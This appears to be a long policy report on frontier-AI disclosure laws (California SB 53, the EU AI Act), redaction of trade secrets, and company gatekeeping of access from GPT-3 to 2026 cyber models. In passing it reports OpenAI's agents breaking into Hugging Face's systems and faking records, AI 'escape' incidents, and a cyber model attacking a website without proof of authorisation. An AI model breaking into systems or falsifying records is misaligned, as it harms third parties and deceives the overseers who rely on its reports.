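The developer also has to agree to this. It can decline to put its model in an enclave, or insist on terms under which only the two parties learn the result. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their tools can enforce any set of rules about information, good or bad, and that the people who write the rules may not want the same things as the people the rules affect.

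## Disclosure laws and their exceptions for trade secrets

Companies choose whether to invite METR in or put a model in a secure enclave. California and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to disclose safety information, while letting them keep trade secrets from the public. California makes companies mark and explain what they cut from published documents, but doesn't make them show anyone the full text. In the EU, companies that follow an official code of practice give the regulator the full text, but don't have to tell the public what they removed.

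### Which companies California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

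Only a handful of models exceed this threshold so far, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027. Outsiders can't easily tell which ones, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about the computing behind their models. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders could verify that the law applies to a company. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

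The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition does not cover, for example, a chatbot that gives patients the wrong drug doses.

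### What the public gets and what only the state gets

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company doesn't have to use outside evaluators.

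Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview would therefore probably count as deployment if the model was above the threshold, because the partners used it to find flaws in their own software. A company can't avoid the report by restricting access, but it can choose the users and doesn't have to explain its choice.

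The public gets much less information when a company uses a model only internally. The company must send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public.

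Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and these reports are confidential too. The definition is narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there were no reported injuries and no sign of anything like $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did fake some records, but it is debatable whether that met this condition. From 2027, the office will report to the legislature on incidents each year without naming companies.

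### A redacted passage in California

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. In a passage about biological weapons, its safety team writes that a new training method raised the model's score on a virology test from 35% to 61%, above the average for human experts. The team also writes that the filter meant to block dangerous requests misses 4% of them, nearly all phrased in one particular way.

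The company decides to publish the assessment with this passage blacked out. SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The training method could qualify as a trade secret, and the phrasing that gets past the filter falls under public safety. The company would find it harder to justify hiding the test scores or the 4%. It might argue that competitors would learn from the jump from 35% to 61% that the method is worth looking for. Anthropic made a similar argument when it withheld its evidence about Mythos Preview's improvement. SB 53 doesn't specify how useful a fact must be to competitors before hiding it becomes "necessary".

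The published version must describe what kind of information was removed and why, as far as the company can without giving away the secret. A note might read "training method removed, trade secret". The note doesn't have to show how long the removed passage is. The company must keep the full text for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state.

A university virologist who doubts the redaction can write to the company or complain to California's Attorney General, but SB 53 gives her no right to see the passage or to appeal. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The Attorney General doesn't automatically see the passage either, so the case might depend on a tip from an employee. SB 53 prohibits companies from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report violations.

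The company could also omit details, which is easier than redacting them, because SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments. It could report only that the model beat experts on a virology test and that the filter stopped most dangerous requests. This is not obviously a redaction, so the company might not have to mention the omission. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

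### Who checks compliance in California

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices, because they know the technology best, and disclose the evidence for government bodies to verify. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

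The statute supports ARI on this point. It doesn't give any state agency the power to test a model or demand the text behind a redaction. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. (One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

Earlier drafts of the California law were stricter. A California Assembly committee added a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not include it. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

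Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but this is difficult if the company promised little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that their discretionary wording limited what regulators could verify. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The law may encourage vague wording, since it is easier to penalise a company for breaking a precise promise than a vague one.

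### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives more power to the regulator. It covers general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. (Mondaq gives the same number but wrongly treats it as the threshold for all general-purpose models.)

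The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under *Article 91*, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, *Article 92* lets the office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A company that refuses access can be fined.

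The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a company's source code, its model weights and even the same access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the Commission's tests, so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. METR had none of these powers when it studied OpenAI's agents.

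The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous twelve months, which might make it harder to appoint evaluators who have recently reviewed a company under a confidentiality agreement. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement, a power over access that SB 53 does not provide.

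Article 78 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces in *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires officials and experts to protect what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe a general pattern in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

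### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. CSET notes that the code is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company gives the AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. It can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version and the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The report must contain all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. The company can't redact anything unless national security law requires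 it.

The report must also cover technical changes that affect risk, such as new training techniques or signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder to understand. This information is similar to the evidence that Anthropic was least able to publish about Mythos Preview. A regulator could assess such evidence without competitors seeing it, if it had qualified staff and kept the evidence secure.

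Companies must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as an existing reference model or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. In the second case, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account. The evaluators must have relevant expertise, good security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The company gives them adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

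Under the code, the company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. Enclaves enforce this kind of protection technically, whereas a legal rule requires the evaluators to trust the company to obey. The evaluators must also reach their conclusions free from the company's control, but the code doesn't clearly rule out a veto over publication like the one Anthropic had over some of METR's reviews.

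### The same passage in the EU

If the invented company signed the code, the AI Office would receive the virology scores, the filter's failure rate and at least a high-level description of the training method. Officials could ask for more detail. The virologist would see only a summary, and only if publishing one was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company could leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", which is arguably broader than trade secrets. The code doesn't require the company to mark or explain these removals.

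Stricter rules apply once the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine. It can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and describe each piece of information it redacted. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also decide that a passage isn't secret, or that an overriding interest requires disclosure. The company then has a week to object, and the Commission can overrule the objection in a decision that gives its reasons.

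This procedure exists mainly so that an accused company can see the evidence against it. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file but can't show it to the company. If the file on OpenAI contained Hugging Face's security records, for example, OpenAI's outside experts could study them, but its own engineers could not. The virologist has no right to see the file or start the procedure.

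Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may avoid disclosure by claiming that basic functions of their systems are secret. The warning is about the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but companies have a similar incentive with general-purpose models, especially where nobody has to justify removing information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its detailed rules took effect eight days later. The first major test came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. In October the AI Office asked both companies about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

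On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not fined either company. The replies aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies told the Commission more than they had already published.

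The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, since it exempts some research before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide whether the official is right. The answer matters for transparency because companies have many of the most capable models internally for some time before anyone else can use them.

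Fines can be much larger than in California. According to KultureGeek, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

### What each audience can check

| Audience | What it can check | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether the published claims are consistent, and any test that people can repeat on a model they can use | Everything published, to competitors and attackers alike, with no way to take it back |
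| California's Office of Emergency Services | Companies' summaries of internal risks and incidents | Limited detail about unreleased models and incidents |
| The EU's AI Office | Full reports, further documents and, if it uses its powers, the model itself | Several companies' test results and technical secrets from one place |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the company or the Commission gives access to | The secrets of the companies it reviews, and its own test questions |

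Public disclosure reaches the most critics, who might catch a mistake that a regulator with a small staff would miss, such as the one in Anthropic's calculation about repeated attacks. But publication is the worst way to disclose a working method of getting past a filter. A regulator can see such a method and make the company answer questions about it, though confidentiality may prevent the regulator from telling the public what it learned. Evaluators often have the skills to find faults that officials would miss, but a company can choose not to invite them back.

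Confidential information held by regulators can also leak. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the information about the planned proceedings was confidential. They may not have worked for the Commission, and they didn't reveal any technical secrets, but a developer deciding how much to put in a Model Report could reasonably worry that its contents would leak too.

### Redactions in reports from 2026

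Anthropic's 2026 risk reports show how these rules might work in practice. Anthropic cited intellectual property for four of the five marked cuts in the Opus 4.6 report and for at least ten in the Mythos Preview report. Outsiders can't tell what share of the Mythos Preview report is missing, and SB 53 wouldn't require Anthropic to disclose it.

SB 53 might require better reasons for cuts, however. It permits them to protect trade secrets, but not for commercial sensitivity alone. The Opus passage that METR considered only commercially sensitive could still be a trade secret. The Mythos Preview note would fit poorly with a duty to describe the justification for a cut, because it mentioned only intellectual property and not Anthropic's worry about what future models might learn.

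SB 53 may not govern these notes. Its redaction rules apply only to documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, and Anthropic could argue that its system cards already satisfy the law and that its risk reports go beyond what the law requires. The rules also don't cover restrictions that a company places by contract on someone else's report, such as OpenAI's limit of thirty quotations in the public analysis of its agents.

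METR could challenge the cuts in the Opus report because Anthropic had shown it the missing passages. Nobody else outside the company had a legal right to do the same. EU rules let approved researchers request data from large online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to read a Model Report.

### Audits as the next step

Developers have generally supported laws of this kind. Anthropic backed SB 53 before it passed, and La Nación reports that the company liked that the bill relies on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* urges Congress to base a national law on those of California, New York and Illinois. Both companies would benefit from one set of rules across the country, and a disclosure law leaves most decisions about their models to them. ARI considers SB 53 too weak to be that national standard and quotes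 Newsom's own comment that the bill "does a little, not enough."

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law that requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year. OpenAI endorsed the law. In November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Auditors with access to the unredacted documents could compare each redaction with the reason given for it. SB 53 doesn't currently require anyone outside the company to do this.

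## GPT-3: access decided by one company

Disclosure laws give the public more information about a model but mostly let the company decide who may use it. OpenAI decided this for GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022, and it wrote, applied and changed all the rules for using the model. Shevlane took GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, so the case is a fair test of his reply to critics who think structured access gives developers too much power.

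### How developers got permission

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta that people had to apply to join. The company said that it wanted the income, and that few organisations could have run such large models themselves anyway. It also wanted to be able to cut off people who misused GPT-3.

Developers in the beta could experiment with GPT-3, but they had to pass another review before launching an application. OpenAI asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to prevent misuse. Packt's *Going live*, part of a 2021 guide to GPT-3, explains that an application counted as live once it served more than five people, even if they all worked for the same company. A developer who skipped the review could lose access without warning, possibly permanently.

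Shevlane writes that OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as picking out keywords in a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, including writing social media posts. Tingiris (2021), in *Understanding use case guidelines*, advised developers to read the published guidelines before investing much time, but warned that they would not know whether OpenAI would allow their application until it was reviewed. According to Packt's *Completing the pre-launch review request*, OpenAI asked for a video demonstration on the review form, so developers needed something to show by then.

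OpenAI also set rules for how applications behaved. In Harish's thread on the company's forum, *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a developer learned that he didn't have to name GPT-3 but could not let users think a human was answering. OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy* also required anyone who wrote a book with GPT-3's help to explain the model's role, for instance in a foreword.

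Chatbots needed a clear purpose. Shevlane gives the example of one that answers only mathematics questions. Its developer could attach a few sample exchanges to every request, including one where the chatbot declines a question about a presidential election. GPT-3 would then tend to follow the pattern and decline other unrelated questions. OpenAI could see these requests, so in theory it would notice if the developer later removed the samples to make the chatbot more general.

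*Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum thread, justifies such limits on the grounds that a chatbot might do harm, for example if someone connected it to machinery. One reply objected that a video game character could hardly mislead anybody in a way that mattered.

### Cutting off Project December

The best-known dispute over these rules involved Jason Rohrer, a game developer who had built a friendly chatbot called Samantha. His website, Project December, let visitors create their own versions, and one man made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. After a newspaper wrote about the man, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. The company replied that people might train chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual, and set conditions that included an automated monitoring tool. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that Rohrer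 refused the conditions and that OpenAI began to cut off his access.

Rohrer argued that consenting adults could choose to talk to an AI and that such conversations were about as private as conversations can be. OpenAI had a reasonable worry too, since Rohrer conceded that some users had probably made sexually explicit chatbots. A regulator or a court might have found a compromise, such as monitoring that flagged only certain kinds of content, but OpenAI decided the dispute while being one side of it.

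### How OpenAI loosened the rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists changes going back to February 2021. OpenAI revised the rules nine times between then and November 2022. The table combines the main revisions with other changes to access.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Private beta opens |
| February 2021 | OpenAI clarifies that it does not permit tweet and Instagram generators |
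| March 2021 | Detailed requirements for case-by-case uses |
| November 2021 | Waiting list ends in supported countries, but review before launch stays |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers still submit applications but no longer wait for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer have to register applications |

OpenAI (2021) said it could end the waiting list because it had better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. It still banned some content, such as adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

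In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022), which lists approval before launch as one way to enforce usage rules. Less than five months later, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval and relied instead on automated and manual checks for violations after launch. By early December it had also released a general chat service to the public, as *The Playground is Open* (Winters, 2022) describes.

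These changes let far more people use OpenAI's models with far less delay, but they didn't give anyone outside the company a say in later changes.

### The case against a company as gatekeeper

Critics worry that a company selling access will make poor or self-interested decisions and won't have to answer to anyone for them.

OpenAI misjudged some risks, by its own account. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. The company limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles, but a trial showed that the limits had little effect on violations. Meanwhile, people were using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. OpenAI was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.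 Any gatekeeper might have made these mistakes with a new technology, and OpenAI could correct them because it still controlled the model.

It's harder to show that commercial interest distorted the decisions. Looser rules brought in more customers, but OpenAI also had better safeguards by then, and outsiders couldn't tell which mattered more. The company discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots and later released one itself. But it also turned away Rohrer just as he was asking for more capacity, which a company interested only in sales would have sold him.

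The evidence on accountability is clearer. More than 300 applications used GPT-3 by March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, so a change in the rules could affect many businesses at once. A year later, OpenAI reported stopping "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse the model, but was still only exploring whether to publish statistics on safety incidents. OpenAI did not respond when The Register, a technology news site, asked about Rohrer's case. Customers can now appeal against enforcement decisions, but those appeals go to OpenAI. Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre behind the transparency index, supported the 2022 best practices but said the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result.

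### Freedom and power

Shevlane accepts that structured access gives the developer power in practice, but he denies that publishing the weights would hand that power to the public. His argument uses a distinction made by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld.

Hohfeld separated several things that people call rights. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines two of them as follows:

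- **Privilege:** a person has a privilege to do something if they have no duty not to do it. Anyone may pick up a shell on a beach, for example. Shevlane calls this a freedom.
- **Power:** a person has a power if they can change their own or somebody else's rights and duties. A ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck gives the sailor a duty he didn't have before.

If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, anyone with a suitable computer could have used the model. Rohrer could have run Samantha without OpenAI's permission. But neither he nor a million other users acting together could have stopped a spammer from using GPT-3. Publishing the weights would have removed most of OpenAI's power over how people used the model without giving that power to anyone else.

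This is a good answer to people who want the public to set the rules, but it's less convincing to people who mainly want nobody to be able to stop them. Rohrer wanted OpenAI to leave his project alone, and publishing the weights would have achieved that. He never asked for power over other developers.

### Two meanings of democratisation

Shevlane sees the same confusion in the word "democratisation". Technology companies often use it to mean that many people can use a product, whereas in politics democracy means that people can influence decisions together. The two meanings can conflict, because once everyone has a copy of a model, a community that votes to forbid some use of it can do little to enforce the vote.

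Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, further divide the democratisation of AI into the democratisation of use, development, profits and governance. They give governance the main role because people need some way to settle conflicts among the other three. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also distinguishes democratic AI from accessible AI, and says that democratic AI requires "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage of the decision.

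By this standard, OpenAI democratised the use of GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022 but not its governance. It also gave customers a small part in development by letting them fine-tune the model through the API. OpenAI kept the profits from selling access, although customers could earn money from their applications.

### What a downloaded copy protects

Shevlane's comparison of freedom and power leaves out another of Hohfeld's categories, immunity. A person has an immunity if somebody else cannot change their rights or duties. For example, civil servants in some countries are immune from dismissal when a new government takes office.

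People who download a model get something similar. The developer can't take the file back, change how it behaves or add a monitoring tool. Rohrer had built Project December on both GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*. OpenAI had already published GPT-2's weights, so it couldn't withdraw that model. When the company began to cut off GPT-3, Samantha kept running on what Futurism calls weaker text algorithms, probably including GPT-2, until Rohrer himself decided to shut the chatbot down.

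The comparison with Hohfeld isn't exact, because his immunities are legal and this one is practical. A licence might let the developer withdraw permission, and the user would then lose the legal right to run the model but still have a working copy. The protection also works only against the developer. A government could ban the model and punish people who kept it, though it would have trouble finding every copy.

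The next table adds a third possibility, in which users elect a body to set the rules for an API.

| | Customer of a company's API | Owner of a downloaded copy | Voter in a body that governs an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to use the model | For uses the company permits | For any use the law and licence permit | For uses the body permits |
| Power over other people's use | None | None | A share |
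| Immunity from losing access | None | Against the developer, in practice | None |

Sharing power might not have helped Rohrer. Many people would probably find a chatbot that imitates a dead woman disturbing, and an elected body could have banned it even though he would have had a vote and perhaps a hearing. Someone who builds an unpopular but harmless application therefore has a good reason to prefer a downloaded model, even if the alternative is access decided by a well-run democratic system. Shevlane does not address this reason in his argument.

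### Who benefits from wide access

Shevlane also doubts that giving everyone the same technology makes them more equal. In his "crude analogy", if handcuffs became widely available, police officers would benefit most, because the law lets them arrest people. Similarly, a company can use AI to monitor its employees, but an employee can't use the same system to monitor the boss.

The analogy works for technologies that depend on authority or data the user already has, but less well for a language model that can write almost anything. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might use GPT-3 to answer a letter from the landlord's lawyer, and would gain more from it than the landlord. But a political party with money for computing could use the same model to write far more propaganda than a local campaign group could. Both examples are consistent with Shevlane's conclusion, which is only that there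 is no simple link between wider availability and more equal power.

He adds that structured access could keep AI from governments that want to use it for repression. OpenAI's current rules show how much this depends on the developer. They require the company's approval for intelligence and law enforcement uses, and its principles for such work prohibit mass domestic surveillance. But the rules also let OpenAI exempt particular partners from some restrictions, for example for national security work. So a powerful customer may be able to negotiate access that an ordinary one can't get.

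### Howard's case for open models

Howard (2023) makes the opposite case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to a proposal for government standards and licences for developing advanced models, but his argument also applies to structured access. He thinks people with the full model have far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service, because they can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build better models, increasing their lead with each generation.

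Howard also doubts that the restrictions would stop dangerous people from getting a full model. They could steal the weights, bribe an employee or spend about $100 million to train their own. Ordinary people would have only the restricted version. He would rather give everyone the full model, regulate harmful uses, and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. More people could then help find and counter threats, as they do in computer security.

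Howard's objection to licensing boards is the most relevant to Shevlane's suggestion of outside regulation. He warns that companies could capture such a board, and that controlling the most powerful technology might make the board the most powerful group in the world. Taking the decision away from OpenAI would not help much if a small, unelected board then decided the same way. But voters and courts can restrain a public body in ways that a company's customers usually can't, so the danger depends a lot on how the board is set up.

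Howard's alternative also has weaknesses. He argues that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it, so the law should regulate use rather than development. But rules for customers would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. He also expected people to be able to train large models together on home computers, but the best-known open-weight models since then have come from companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Users can download these models only because the companies chose to publish them.

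### Have open models spread power?

Tse and colleagues list several ways open weights might spread power. New companies can enter the market more easily, people in poorer countries can adapt advanced models, and more people can influence how AI is developed and governed. They add that these benefits don't settle whether a developer should release any particular model.

Some of this has happened. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Its main comparisons count only downloads of models less than a year old, to exclude automatic downloads of old models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Developers outside the top 20 later increased their share from 20% to more than half. Reposted copies of the big companies' models don't explain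 this increase, because the researchers credited downloads of adapted models to the original model's developer.

The researchers also see signs that power may be concentrating again, this time in China. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team made up about 14% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. Developers have become less open about training data as well. Models with disclosed training data made up 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

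These figures cover only models that people can download. GPT-3 isn't among them, so OpenAI's falling share doesn't show that the company became less powerful. Its share on Hugging Face may have fallen partly because it was selling its best models through an API instead.

Other researchers doubt that openness reduces the dominance of large companies at all. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* argues that claims about open AI often distract from how concentrated the industry is. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that a few large companies have disproportionate influence over what counts as "open", and that companies can improve their reputations by publishing selected parts of a system without giving up any power. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) is also critical, but argues that smaller companies may learn from open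 models and catch up.

Both sides can find support in Meta's record. A company that built a product on Llama 4 can keep using and changing the model without asking Meta, so it has more independence than OpenAI gave Rohrer. But the company had no say when Meta moved to a closed model, and if it wants a newer open one, it has to rely on another developer to publish it.

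## How Anthropic and OpenAI chose users for their cyber models

In 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to get approval before launching GPT-3 applications, but vetting returned in 2026 for models that were good at hacking. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI let people who defend computer systems apply for access and verify their identity. OpenAI's programme was open to far more people and had clearer rules, but both companies still made the final decision about who got access.

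### The organisations Anthropic picked

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are American. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but didn't name them.

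Partners could use the model only for defence, such as searching their own software for flaws or staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic expected them to share lessons with each other where they could. Their contracts included the confidentiality terms that Anthropic relaxed in May. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

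To explain its choices, Anthropic said only that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers could target. This is sensible, since a flaw in Windows affects far more people than a flaw in one shop's website, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic included one software maker and not another. Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They would be on almost anyone's list of important software makers, so their selection isn't evidence of favouritism, but outsiders had no detailed criteria for judging less obvious choices. The announcement gave only open-source maintainers a way to apply.

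On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. White House officials had opposed an earlier plan to add about 70, Hindustan Times reported in *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that new partners had to meet its security requirements, which it didn't list, and that a successful attack on any of these partners could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than would be affected if a country of six million lost all its hospital computers.

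### Organisations and governments without access

Indian payment companies were asking for access within ten days of the first announcement. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, which wanted to look for flaws in their own systems.

Most European governments were also outside the programme. In April, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model and published its findings.

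Banks had a similar problem. The Next Web reports that Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks couldn't otherwise test themselves realistically against an attacker who had the model. Few attackers would have it while Anthropic restricted it, so the argument was mainly about preparing for when attackers had something similar. British banks had not settled their access at the end of May either, according to remarks by the governor of the Bank of England reported by GARP, an association of risk managers.

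Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its cyber model in late May, but ENISA waited more than three months for Anthropic to provide it. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the negotiations covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. This question is awkward for any government that uses a model on a company's servers, because scanning government software for flaws can mean showing the company both the software and the flaws.

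In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's leading models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost access while some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version. ENISA may have lost only a promised place, since it had said earlier that month that it was still negotiating. It got Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). An unnamed source in the same article said the UK institute hadn't received Mythos 5.1 either.

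Anthropic could refuse the EU access to its own model, but it couldn't stop a competitor from offering one. In May, the European Commission was discussing access to a different cyber model with OpenAI, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

### How Trusted Access for Cyber worked

OpenAI began its programme in February, two months before Glasswing. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explains that someone who asks a model to find the flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them. The wording is the same either way, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking.

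Individuals went through an automated identity check. Organisations filled in a form about themselves and their security work, and the person applying had to show government identification. OpenAI's terms limited participants to authorised defensive work by their own staff and prohibited them from sharing their access. A customer that gave false information breached its contract. If someone used a customer's access to break the rules and a third party suffered losses, the customer had to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on its liability.

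By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI sets out in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Model and access | Who could use it | Security work it was meant for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary customers | General programming, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws and checking repairs |
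| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group protecting critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working attack, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the website and tried it successfully on a test service. The request named a target but included no proof that the user had permission to attack it. At this level, OpenAI relied mainly on its vetting and monitoring of users to prevent crime.

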